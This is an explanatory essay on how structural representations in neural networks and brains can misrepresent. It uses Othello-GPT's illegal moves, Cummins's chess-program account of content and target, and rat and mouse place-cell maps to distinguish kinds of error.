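# Misrepresentation and error in structural representations inside neural networks

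## How a network's internal structure can represent something, and five ways to explain its mistakes

A structural representation stands for something because the relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it is about. On a street map, for example, the lines form the same pattern as the streets. Philosophers of mind have long proposed that brains contain structures of this kind, and in recent years researchers have looked for them inside artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical settings to fit examples. A map can be wrong, so if a network contains something like a map, that structure can presumably be wrong too, and it may cause some of the network's mistakes. It is difficult to show that it caused a particular mistake, because several different faults can produce the same output.

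The board game Othello is a simple case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 5.17% for a version trained on human championship games and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

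So illegal predictions are rare, but they happen. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sort them into moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. They also found that the chance of an illegal move rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58. (That figure adds up all the probability the network gives to illegal moves, so it is not comparable with the 0.01%, which counts only top predictions.)

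Suppose it is black's turn and the network's top prediction is G3, an empty square. Black already holds E3 and F3, the two nearest squares to its left, and no line of white discs runs in any direction from G3 to another black disc. A disc on G3 would trap nothing, so the move is illegal. It would have been legal if F3 were white, so the network may internally represent F3 as white. But the network could also output G3 if it contained nothing that corresponds to a board, or if it represented F3 correctly and made a mistake afterwards.

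### From the list of moves to the prediction

Othello-GPT is a sequence model, which means that it takes a series of items, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its tokens are the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, whereas a chatbot's are words or pieces of words. Othello-GPT is trained by next-token prediction. The network receives the opening part of a game and assigns probabilities to the next move. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's settings so that the move that actually came next would have received more probability, and repeats this process for millions of games.

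The procedure includes no description of a board. But in random games no strategy favours one legal move over another, so a network does best by spreading its probability over the legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board. This is a reason to expect a network to track the board, though it does not show that any network does.

Othello-GPT has eight layers between its input and output. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced and computes new ones, 512 for every move so far. These numbers are the network's activations. One can treat a set of 512 activations as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, so two patterns of activation can be near each other or far apart, or differ in a particular direction. Relations like these could mirror something outside the network. If a pattern of activations represents the board, the pattern is the *vehicle*, the physical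 or computational state that does the representing, as ink does on a map. Its *content* is how it represents the board as being, and its *target* is whatever the system is using it to represent on that occasion, here the actual board. The kind of error at issue here occurs when the content doesn't match the target.

Nobody can read the board directly from the 512 numbers in an Othello-GPT activation, so researchers train a *probe*, a small model that takes a network's activations as input and outputs some property of interest. They fit the probe to many pairs of activations and true board states until it can predict from new activations whether each square is black, white or empty. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that probes help find out how a network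 encodes information, and that how the network uses it is a separate question.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers carry out an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change activations, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe an early, simple case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single unit whose activation followed the reviewer's mood. The network produced negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The equivalent intervention in Othello-GPT is to edit the activations until the probe's output for F3 changes from black to white, then check whether the network predicts the moves that are legal on the altered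 board.

Much of this literature calls such an internal board a *world model*, meaning an internal structure that mirrors the states and rules of the domain on which researchers trained the network. The term is loose, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg try to tighten it. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into the network's input, and $f_1$ the computation up to some layer. The activations at that layer contain a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ such that

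$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In Othello, $w$ is the game in progress, $\alpha$ turns it into a list of moves, $\varphi(w)$ is the board, and $g$ is the probe. Reading the board off the activations gives the same result as looking at the board itself. Both functions have to be simple, since a sufficiently complicated $g$ could compute the board even if the network didn't represent it. The definition covers only states, not how moves change them. It also allows for approximation, since real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. According to the paper that proposes the definition, many may combine a partial world model with assorted shortcuts.

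### When a structure represents something

The mirroring in a structural representation also has an exact definition, which Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets out in much this form. Take some internal states and some external items. There is a *structural correspondence* between them if a mapping $f$ assigns an external item to each internal state, and an internal relation $R'$ holds between two states exactly when an external relation $R$ holds between the items assigned to them:

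$$R'(a,b) \iff R(f(a), f(b))$$

Suppose a map has three dots, to which $f$ assigns Paris, Berlin and Warsaw. Let $R$ be "lies west of" and $R'$ be "is to the left of". Paris lies west of Berlin and Berlin west of Warsaw, so if the dots run in that order from left to right, the correspondence holds for every pair. If the printer swaps the last two dots, the Paris dot is still to the left of both others, but the Warsaw dot is now to the left of the Berlin dot. The map is then wrong about Berlin and Warsaw but right about the other two pairs. Both relations in this example are spatial, but $R$ and $R'$ need not be of the same type. In a network, $R'$ could be a distance or a direction among activations.

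Such correspondences are easy to find, because anyone free to choose $f$ and $R'$ can match almost any structure to almost any other. Most theorists therefore also require that the system *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that later processing is sensitive to it and that the correspondence helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement in two. Causal sensitivity, which concerns the inner side of the correspondence, requires the internal relation to affect later processing. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of their hues may well match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the match doesn't affect processing. Networks can fail in the same way. Li, Viégas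 and Wattenberg imagine activations in two parts, where one part contains a good world model but the later layers take their input only from the other. A probe would find the board in the first part, but editing it there would not change the network's output.

Success relevance requires that the system's success depend on how well its internal structure matches that particular external structure. Williams's example is a frog in whose brain the distances among patterns of activity happen to match the distances among asteroids in a far-off galaxy. The frog's brain may even use the distances among its activity patterns, but the asteroids don't help explain how the frog gets by. What counts as success for a network depends on its task, which Williams thinks should be identified by looking at the network's training. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to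 solve them)*, hold that the match has to be only as close as the task demands, so a map that distorts something its user never relies on can still work.

A system may use the relations between its internal states or respond to each state separately. Someone using a map to travel from Paris to Berlin relies on the distance and direction between two dots, and either dot alone would be of little help. Artiga contrasts this with a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on in response to the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The cell's on and off states correspond to the presence and absence of the sound, but the cricket reacts to each state separately and does not use the relation between them. The cell counts as a structural representation under loose definitions but not under stricter ones. The same question arises for networks that encode game boards. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends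 entirely on how discs are positioned relative to one another in lines, but a probe that reads the 64 squares one at a time does not establish that later layers depend on relations among the encodings of those squares.

### Five explanations of one illegal move

Calling the G3 prediction a *misrepresentation* implies that the network has and uses a representation of the board, and that this representation doesn't match the real board. On this explanation, F3 is black on the real board but white on the internal one, where G3 is a legal move. An accurate probe should then read F3 as white. Other moves that are legal only if F3 is white should also gain probability, and moves that need F3 to be black should lose it. Changing F3 to black in the internal representation should make the network stop predicting G3.

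The information a state carries isn't enough to show that the state is wrong. This diagnosis also requires an assumption about the task the state serves or how later processing interprets it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare a person with normal sight to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are, but only the person wearing the glasses reaches to the wrong side.

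*Absent representation* is the possibility that no internal structure corresponds to the board well enough, or in the right role, to count as representing it. Good play doesn't rule this out. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a long table of move sequences, with nothing in it that anyone would call a model of the game. Othello has far too many games for a table, but a network might rely on what *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls superficial statistics, such as which squares tend to come up after which others. The G3 prediction would then come from a pattern that usually works but failed here. If so, no single altered board would explain the network's predictions, and editing the supposed encoding of F3 would have no systematic effect on them. Two move orders that reach the same position might also produce different predictions,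 because the network would be responding to the list of moves.

A mistake may also be a case of *accurate representation of another target*, where the internal structure closely matches something other than what the researcher had in mind. For example, it might match the board as it stood before black's previous turn, when F3 was still white. The mismatches with the current board would then appear only on squares that had changed since, and a probe trained to read the earlier board would get those squares right.

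*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) imagines a network that correctly judges whether two things are the same, except that it treats one pair of different things as the same. The network can naturally be described as misrepresenting that pair, but it can also be described as correctly computing a slightly different relation that includes the exception. The paper mentions that someone might prefer the first description because it ascribes a simpler algorithm to the network, or because the larger system may treat the odd answer as a mistake to correct. Which description is right depends on what determines a representation's content, and theories differ on that.

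In *faulty use*, the internal board is accurate and the mistake arises in the processing that reads it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves, so an error can enter at either step. In this case F3 is black on the internal board as well as the real one, but the later layers still favour G3, perhaps because they miscalculate which lines of discs a move would trap. A good probe should then read the position correctly, and G3 should be illegal on the internal board too. Setting F3 to black would change nothing, so a repair would have to alter the later computation.

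*Probe error* explains why a researcher might choose the wrong one of the other diagnoses, not why the network made the illegal move. If the probe reads F3 as white when the network represents it as black, faulty use will look like misrepresentation. A powerful probe might also compute the correct board from traces of the moves in the activations, even though the network never computed one. An absent representation will then look like an accurate board badly used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the first Othello-GPT probes, which were nonlinear and so could do some computing of their own. If the probe is at fault, a probe of another design, or one trained on other positions, may well give a different colour for F3, while the network still predicts G3.

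## Cummins's chess program and the gap between content and target

Calling the G3 prediction a misrepresentation assumes that Othello-GPT's internal board is supposed to match the current position and not, say, the position one turn earlier. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) built a theory of error around assumptions of this kind, starting from an imaginary chess program.

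The program stores a position as a matrix with one entry for each square, which names the piece there or is 0 if the square is empty. It is playing white in an endgame, with a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone black king, and the current position is P1. A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD generates a sequence of moves, M, made up of a predicted move by the black king, a possible reply by the white king, and a second predicted move by the black king. To evaluate M, the subroutine needs a representation of P2, the position M would lead to, but the matrix it builds fits a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. LOOK-AHEAD therefore evaluates M as leading to a stalemate and rejects a good king move, and the program concedes a draw.

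The matrix accurately describes P3, and LOOK-AHEAD correctly classifies P3 as a stalemate. But the program uses the matrix to represent the position after M, which is P2. In Cummins's terms, the matrix's content is P3, because P3 is the position that satisfies it, and its target is P2. An error occurs when the target does not satisfy the content.

According to Cummins, P2 is the target even though the matrix shows P3 because of the job of the mechanism that built the matrix. He calls a mechanism with the function of representing some particular thing an *intender*, though the word implies no conscious intention. A chess program might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever matrix is in that variable as the current position. The mechanism that fills the variable therefore has the current position as its target, and the state of the game determines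 which position that is. Another variable might hold the position after M. If the program put the P3 matrix in both variables, the matrix could be correct in one and an error in the other. The program doesn't need to store a sentence such as "the position after M is P3", because storing the P3 matrix in the second variable has the same effect.

An error therefore need not involve a falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that pronounceable non-words have the same effect. An exam asks for the best description of the effect, but the student remembers only the first statement, which is true but is the wrong answer. Similarly, an internal board that exactly matches the position one turn earlier is wrong if its target is the current board but right if its target is the previous one. Inspecting the internal board alone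 therefore cannot show whether it misrepresents one target or accurately represents another.

### Horses, cows and the disjunction problem

Cummins began with error because existing theories of representation had trouble explaining it. According to the simplest causal theory, an internal state represents whatever causes it, so a state caused by cows represents cows. Suppose a horse triggers this state one dark night. We would naturally say that someone has mistaken a horse for a cow. But horses are now among the state's causes, so the theory implies that the state represents "cow or horse", which correctly describes a horse. Every apparent mistake adds to what the state represents. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, a name that Cummins credits to Jerry Fodor.

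The same problem arises in neural networks. Suppose a pattern in Othello-GPT's activations usually appears when F3 is white, but also appears after a few unusual sequences of moves that leave F3 black. On a simple causal theory, the pattern represents "either F3 is white or one of those sequences has occurred". That is true even when one of the sequences has left F3 black, so the network would have represented the game correctly.

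Fodor's own solution, which Johnson (2002) explains in *Structural Semantics*, relies on an asymmetry. Horses trigger the "cow" state only because they can look like cows, so they wouldn't trigger it if cows didn't, but cows would still trigger it even if horses didn't. Fodor concludes that the state represents only cows. Johnson replies that both animals trigger the state through a look they share, so the state could just as well represent that look. The horse does have that look, so the mistake disappears again. Fodor adds a condition that links the look to the animal that produces it, but Johnson objects that horses produce it too.

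Cummins calls such cures "rather precious" and thinks the problem is more basic. A representation is misapplied when it is applied to something it isn't true of, so different things must determine what it is true of (its content) and what it is applied to (its target), and the two must be able to vary independently. If the content of the chess program's matrix determined its target, the target would be P3 and the matrix would be correct. If the target determined the content, the matrix would represent P2 whatever its entries were, and it would again be correct.

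Theories that derive content from how a system uses a representation run into a similar difficulty. In the chapter after *More about Error*, the third in his book, Cummins imagines someone who denies that the program misplayed. Perhaps it was playing "schess", a game in which what it did was a winning move. If the matrix means whatever its role in the program makes it mean, nothing rules this out. One could equally describe Othello-GPT as a flawless player of a game in which G3 is legal. (Cummins makes related objections to accounts on which content depends on use in successful action.)

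### Content as isomorphism

In a chapter that Johnson quotes at length, Cummins proposes that structure, rather than causes or use, fixes content. A structure $R$ represents a structure $C$ if the two are *isomorphic*, meaning that every object and every relation in $C$ has exactly one counterpart in $R$, and whenever a relation holds among some objects in $C$, the corresponding relation holds among their counterparts in $R$. One entry in the chess matrix represents a square only because it belongs to a matrix that is isomorphic to a whole board. Cummins does not require the system to exploit the correspondence.

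As a result, a structure represents everything to which it is isomorphic. Cummins's example is a toy car called the Autobot. As the car moves, its cogwheels pull a card through it, and a pin that follows a jagged slit in the card steers the wheels. The slit is isomorphic to the route through a maze, so the car gets through. But the slit is also isomorphic to the same route with left and right turns swapped, and the car will go wrong if someone inserts the card upside down. Cummins accepts that the card represents both routes. The car succeeds because the card represents its target, among other things, and the car exploits that match.

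A stranger consequence of Cummins's theory is that a structure is always accurate about whatever it represents, because representing something just means matching it. All error must then come from applying a structure to a target it doesn't match. Johnson compares this to a traveller misusing an accurate map of Michigan's Upper Peninsula to get around Florida. She concludes that Cummins has explained errors of performance but not misrepresentation. The dispute seems to be mostly about words, because most people would call a structure a misrepresentation if it doesn't match the target a system applies it to.

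Misapplication in this sense differs from faulty use, though. LOOK-AHEAD correctly uses the matrix it receives. The discussion that follows *More about Error* gives the parallel case of Sherlock Holmes, who will accuse the wrong person if someone misinforms him, even if his reasoning is perfect. If we separate content from use, we can attribute the error here to the information rather than the reasoning.

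Ruth Millikan (2000) raises a more damaging objection in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. Whether two physical things are isomorphic depends on which of their parts and relations one counts and how one pairs them, and Cummins leaves that choice open. If someone reads each entry in the P3 matrix as being about a different, suitably chosen square, the same matrix represents P2, and the program made no mistake. Millikan points out that with the right reading, the matrix could represent any chess position.

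Her remedy is a *projection rule*, a definite way of getting from the representation to what it represents. The part of the system that uses the representation is its *consumer*, and the projection rule is the one that natural selection or learning has designed the consumer to follow. A malfunction in the consumer therefore does not change the content.

The choice of rule for reading a representation matters more for neural networks than for chess programs, because a chess program's matrix at least has rows and columns, while the activations in an Othello-GPT layer have no labels. A probe may read those activations by a different rule from the one the later layers use. A successful intervention on the activations is evidence that the two rules agree, at least roughly.

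Millikan's rule makes content depend partly on use, and Cummins resists this. He and several colleagues argue in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006) that a representation can have content that its system can't currently exploit, and that theories based on function can't allow for such content. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network that could be an example, in which the later layers take no input from the part that contains a good world model. Cummins could say that this part still represents the world. But if the rest of the network doesn't use it, errors in it can't explain the network's mistakes, so Millikan's requirement is safer for diagnosing them.

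It is also doubtful that every representation in a network works by mirroring. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, considers how theories of resemblance might apply to neural networks and argues that non-resembling representations are better suited to some tasks, such as capturing abstract properties and tracking individuals. For instance, a network might have a single unit that registers whose turn it is. Cummins's distinction between content and target could apply to that unit, but his theory of content would do little to explain what the unit represents.

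### Forced and unforced errors

Some errors occur because a system has no means of representing its target correctly. *More about Error* gives the example of a map with only three colours, which can't show the borders of every possible arrangement of territories. Cummins calls these *forced errors*. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the system's scheme for representing some domain, meaning the full set of representations available to it, which may be activation patterns. Suppose the system applies a representation $r$ from $\mathcal{R}$ to a target $t$ in that domain. The error is forced if

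$$\text{no element of } \mathcal{R} \text{ represents } t$$

and unforced if

$$\text{some element of } \mathcal{R} \text{ represents } t, \text{ but } r \text{ does not}$$

Someone who has never heard of voles may have to classify one as a mouse, but a zoologist who makes the same mistake had the right category available.

For example, suppose a board-tracking network uses a single value for the colour of both F3 and F4. It can represent any position in which the two discs match. If F3 is black and F4 is white, every available pattern is wrong about at least one of them, and neither choice is better. These errors are forced, so they should occur in every game that reaches such a position, whatever the order of moves, and no edit that stays within the network's code could correct both squares at once.

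Now suppose the network has a separate value for each square but still represents F3 as white when it is black. The error is unforced, because a correct pattern was available. The network may well represent the same position correctly when it arises through a different order of moves. A researcher could then copy the activations for F3 from that game into the game with the error. If the wrong colour caused the G3 prediction, that prediction should disappear.

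Unforced errors can be corrected by processing the moves better, whereas forced errors require a richer representational scheme. Cummins says that forced errors are hard to correct because a new scheme amounts to a change of architecture, but this fits a hand-written program better than a trained network. Training could replace the value shared by F3 and F4 with two separate values without anyone adding a layer. An error in such a network is therefore forced only relative to the scheme the network has at a given stage of training.

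A system may also be unable to make full use of a rich code. English grammar allows clauses to be nested without limit, but people lose track at a depth of about three. *More about Error* similarly mentions that Paul Smolensky had devised a way for neural networks to encode complex hierarchical structures, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, but that for several years it was unclear how far networks could use it. If Othello-GPT encoded every disc correctly but its later layers could not follow long lines of discs, its illegal moves would result from faulty use, and neither a richer code nor a more accurate representation of the board would help.

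### How large an error is and how much it matters

Maps and representations of chess positions can be partly right, so Cummins replaces the choice between correct and incorrect with degrees of accuracy. This does not require degrees of truth, because accuracy is a relation between a representation and its target. A board with one wrong disc is more accurate than a board with ten. This is compatible with his view that every structure perfectly represents whatever it is isomorphic to. Each board perfectly represents some position, but the position represented by the board with ten wrong discs is further from the actual one.

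The seriousness of an error depends on how much the outcome relies on accuracy, not on the error's size. Confusing mass with weight can produce large numerical errors, but they do no harm if the only task is to find which of two nearby objects has more mass. A small mistake about a mushroom, however, can be fatal. In Othello, a network's internal board might have ten wrong discs that affect no legal move, and its predictions would all be legal. Another board might be wrong only about F3 and lead the network to predict an illegal move on G3.

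The accuracy of the internal board and the seriousness of its errors therefore need separate measurements. The share of squares that a probe reads correctly estimates accuracy, but it is a poor measure of seriousness because it gives every square the same weight. The rate of illegal predictions comes closer to measuring seriousness, though some of those predictions may be due to faulty use of the board. A probe that is right about 99% of the 64 squares could still be reading a board with about two wrong squares in every three positions, and whether those errors matter depends on where they are.

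A representation's accuracy is distinct from how well it works. Cummins points out that accuracy can take too much time or effort to be worth having. A field mouse may be better off with a quick system that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slow one that rarely errs, as long as neither mistakes a hawk for a crow. The quick system is less accurate but more effective, which would be a contradiction if accuracy were defined as effectiveness. Similarly, a small network might predict moves best with a somewhat inaccurate representation of the board, if a perfect one took up capacity it needed for working out which moves are legal.

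### What fixes the target without a designer

The target in the chess example is easy to identify because a programmer named the variable CURRENT_POSITION and wrote the rest of the program on the assumption that it would contain the current position. Othello-GPT has no named variables. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict moves, and nobody decided that any of its activations should represent a board. The main objection to applying Cummins's theory to trained networks is that their representations have no target, and without one the internal board can't be wrong.

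The objection has some force even for ordinary programs. Johnson observes that a variable's name is only a reminder to the programmer of what the variable is for. One of her own programs was meant to average five grades, 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71. Because of a counting mistake, it divided their sum, 379, by 6 instead of 5 and stored 63.2 in a variable called Average. The true average is 75.8. If the variable's function is whatever the code computes, then its function was to hold the sum divided by six, and it did so without error. If its function is its purpose, the result was an error, but the purpose seems to come from Johnson herself. The first view would also rule out errors in trained networks, while the second seems to require a designer, which those networks lack.

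Cummins says a representation's target is what the system "expects" to find when it looks the representation up, by which he means an assumption built into the system's design. He rejects the view that the target is whatever the system must represent to succeed, since a system can succeed by luck. It might reject a bad move for the wrong reason, because it misrepresented the consequences. But Johnson's dilemma also applies to the word "design", which can refer to how a system works or to what someone meant it to do.

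Biology offers a solution, since organs have functions but no designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), proponents of such theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it fails to secrete any. Millikan notes that Cummins wants to explain the "intended" target in this way, perhaps with a theory like hers. Her theory allows functions to come from learning as well as natural selection, so it extends readily to networks that acquire their structure through training.

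Johnson takes a further difficulty from Cummins's later discussion of targets, which is how a mechanism can have the function of representing something that it has never represented accurately. Cummins replies that the target is the thing whose degree of fit with the representation explains what the mechanism contributes to the system. Suppose a traveller gets around one city with a map that perfectly fits another, slightly different city. Explaining where the traveller succeeds and where they get lost requires comparing the map with the first city, so that city is the target.

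The same reasoning gives Othello-GPT a target. Training favours settings that assign little probability to illegal moves. If earlier layers produce an internal board that later layers use to rule out illegal moves, training will have preserved and refined that board because it matched the real position well enough to improve the predictions. The current position is then the board's target, even if the match was never perfect and nobody planned for a board. Error is still possible even though training helps fix both the target and Millikan's projection rule. Training settles in general how later layers read the activations and what the board is for, but the activations determine the content on a particular turn, and that content can differ from the actual position in the game.

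In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory develops a consumer-based theory of this sort for one algorithm that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to encode words. Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. So training may fix a target other than the one an observer would expect. The target is harder to determine for a language model, where it could be the world or only the text, than in the Othello case.

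The appeal to training has another weakness, which Cummins raises against evolutionary theories in the chapter after *More about Error*. A frog snaps at flies, but if nearly all the small dark specks around it are flies, natural selection would favour a state that represents specks as much as one that represents flies. Suppose Othello-GPT computes the colour of F3 by a shortcut that gave the right answer in every training game. Training would have favoured the shortcut equally whether its target was the actual colour or the shortcut's own output. When the shortcut fails in a new game, the network has made an error on the first description but not on the second, and the training record alone gives no reason to prefer either. If the shortcut had sometimes failed during training and led to illegal predictions, those failures would have raised the network's measured error, which would be a reason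 to prefer the first description.

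## The rat's cognitive map and error as failed correspondence

On Cummins's theory, a map is always accurate about whatever it is isomorphic to, and errors occur when a system applies it to something else. Other philosophers hold that a structure represents whatever it must resemble for the system using it to succeed, and that it is wrong wherever that resemblance fails. Their standard example is the rat's cognitive map.

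The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells whose spots are close together tend to fire together. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) explain in *Structural representations* that the pattern of joint activity therefore resembles the pattern of distances in the rat's surroundings. The cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, and these sequences correspond to paths it could take. Perhaps the rat runs through several paths in this way and picks the shortest.

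Suppose a rat stands at a junction where two corridors lead to the same food. The left corridor is 2 metres long and the right one 3 metres. Two spots on the right, P and Q, are 1.5 metres apart, but their cells, $p$ and $q$, fire together as strongly as the cells of neighbouring spots. Let $f$ assign each cell its spot, let $R'$ be strong joint activity, and let $R$ be closeness. The correspondence fails for this pair because $R'(p,q)$ holds but $R(f(p),f(q))$ does not. When the rat mentally rehearses the right-hand route, the sequence of firing cells jumps from $p$ to $q$, so the route seems about 1.5 metres long. The rat therefore turns right and walks a metre further than it had to.

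The rat's planning was sound, since turning right would have been the better choice in a maze where P and Q were neighbours. The error depends on a mismatch between the map and the maze at a point the rat relies on. If the same distortion had affected a part of the map that neither route crosses, this trip would have gone well.

Cummins would say that the rat has a perfect map of a different maze and has applied it to this one. On the newer accounts, the map represents this maze inaccurately, so they have to explain why a map that fits another maze better is still about this one.

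### The history behind success and failure

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that joint activity stands for closeness because of its history. It came to guide rats' choice of routes because it usually matched closeness, and that match helped them reach their goals. A particular map can therefore fail to match closeness, as ours does at P and Q, without changing what joint activity stands for. The map's match with some other maze doesn't count, because the rat doesn't exploit it. Shea had already defended the requirement that a match be exploited in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014).

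The account also needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer's wishes. Shea's standard is the *task function*, an outcome that a system produces robustly (from a range of starting points and in varied conditions) and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. Reaching food is a plausible task function for the rat, but turning left is not, because the rat turns left only when that leads to food.

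In a reply to reviewers of the book, Shea points out that behaviour can be successful in this sense without being good, as when someone stabs a person in the heart. A misrepresentation explains a failure when the behaviour would have suited the world as represented but doesn't suit the world as it is. Not every failure is evidence of a false map. If a rat navigates badly after a brain injury, the explanation may lie in damage to the vehicle, the tissue that carries the representation, rather than in what the tissue represented.

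Because learning from feedback is one of Shea's stabilising processes, the account extends to trained networks, as Millikan's does.

### Similarity as a cause

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the stronger claim that the resemblance between map and maze literally causes the rat's success, and that a lack of it causes failure. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which $X$ causes $Y$ if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed $X$ alone would change $Y$. Here $X$ is the degree of structural similarity between the map and the relevant part of the maze, and $Y$ is the degree of success, for example how often the rat finds the food.

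They imagine testing the claim by letting a rat learn a maze and then distorting the joint activity of its place cells by a chosen amount. If the rat exploits the similarity, its performance should worsen in proportion to the distortion. They expect this to hold only within limits, since a map can also be too detailed to be useful. The distortion must impair performance only by reducing the similarity. A drug that scrambled the cells but also made the rat sluggish would prove little, as would an edit to a neural network's activations that disrupted unrelated processing.

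Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's structure explains what the rat *does*, but not whether it succeeds. This is their reply to a possible objection that the experimenter has changed only the map, so the map's structure must be the cause and its similarity to the maze adds nothing to the explanation. In the example above, the distorted map makes the rat turn right. If someone shortened the right corridor to 1.5 metres by removing the stretch between P and Q, the same map and the same turn would take the rat to the food by the quickest route. A rat with an accurate map of the old maze would now turn left and lose time. To predict which turns are mistakes, we need to know how the map compares with the maze.

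Matej Kohár has since revived the objection, arguing that the structure of the vehicle is enough to explain success. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) reply in *Meaning from matching* that similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. They are right, but a critic could still describe the map and the maze separately and never mention similarity. That description would need a new entry for every combination of map and maze, whereas the degree of match predicts success in all of them.

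### Mice with their maps turned round

An experiment with mice partly resembles the imagined one. Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus*, trained 14 male mice to dig for a reward in one of four cups in the corners of a rectangular chamber. There were two such chambers, with the same shape but different visual features on the walls and different rewarded corners. Before each trial, the researchers disoriented the mouse by putting it in a tube on a platform that turned back and forth.

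A rectangle looks the same after half a turn. If the reward is in a corner with a long wall to the right, the diagonally opposite corner has one too, and only the features on the walls distinguish the two corners. About 75% of the digs in each chamber were in one of the two corners on the rewarded diagonal. On the first day, the mice were no more likely to choose the correct corner than its opposite. On the second and third days, they dug in the correct corner more often than in any other, but they still made errors.

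The researchers also recorded from the hippocampus, using electrodes (86 cells in seven mice on the first day) and calcium imaging, which makes active cells visible under a microscope (839 cells in five mice). They mapped where each cell fired on each trial, then rotated the map in quarter turns to find the rotation that best matched the map from another trial. For most cells, this was 0° or 180°. The map lined up with the shape of the chamber but sometimes rotated by half a turn between trials, and its alignment predicted where the mice dug.

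So a mismatch in the map went with an error in navigation, as the theory predicts. The map was lined up wrongly with the chamber, much as Cummins's Autobot goes astray when someone inserts its card upside down. This isn't quite the same mismatch as in the example of P and Q. Turning a map round leaves every distance on it unchanged, so joint activity could still have mirrored closeness perfectly, and a researcher who compared only the distances would find nothing wrong. The misalignment can still be called a failed correspondence, since cells that had fired at one end of the chamber now fired at the other.

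The evidence is also correlational. Gagliardi and colleagues did not rotate the maps directly, and an error about the mouse's heading elsewhere in the brain may have caused the errors in both the place cells and the digging. Other researchers have found that direction-tracking cells outside the hippocampus align to geometry in a similar way. The experiment therefore doesn't pass Woodward's test, though it shows what an intervention should aim to reproduce.

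Most of the cells kept aligning with the chamber's shape even as the mice learned to use the features on the walls. Efficient performance correlated with changes in how fast the cells fired. Someone who looked only at where each cell fired would miss these changes and might conclude that the mice had found the right corner without using the hippocampus.

Place cells may also leave out information that a navigator needs. Duvelle and Grieves recorded place cells in rats in a maze of four connected rooms, and changed which rooms the rats could pass between. The rats adapted, but their place cells did not encode the changes. If one of these rats heads for a passage that is now closed, its place cells do not represent the passage as either open or closed, so they have not misrepresented it. The mistake must come from something else that tracks the connections, or from the lack of any such tracking.

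### Whether the rat uses the map as a map

The example of P and Q assumed that the rat plans by following joint activity from cell to cell. Elisabeth Camp questions this in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, a review of Shea's book, by describing several ways a brain might use place cells. In the simplest, the brain keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved. Joint activity may have helped compile the list, but the rat plans with the list alone. In a richer system, the rat plans with chains of jointly active cells, and the time taken to get from one cell to the next measures distance. In the richest, activity spreads through the whole population at once and represents relations across much of the environment.

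These systems would make different mistakes. If the rat plans from a list, distorting the joint activity of $p$ and $q$ after the list is complete should not affect its route. If it plans with chains, the distortion should affect every route through both spots. In his reply, Shea accepts that the list would not be a structural representation of closeness and that much of the evidence he cites is compatible with it. He counts the chains as a structural representation, but thinks only the richest system should be called a cognitive map.

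John Krakauer, another reviewer, doubts that the sequences recorded in the hippocampus cause rats to navigate as they do. Shea cites newer evidence from humans that they may, but agrees it is not conclusive. The rat might instead rely on a *successor representation*, which encodes how much time it can expect to spend in each place in the near future, given where it is now and how it usually behaves. Shea would regard this as a representation too, but it would change the diagnosis of some errors. If a rat nearly always runs straight from P to Q, a successor representation might link the two strongly even though they are far apart. It would then be a distorted map of distances, but it could be an accurate record of the rat's habits. The problem of accurate representation of another target therefore arises again, here in the example philosophers treat as the clearest.

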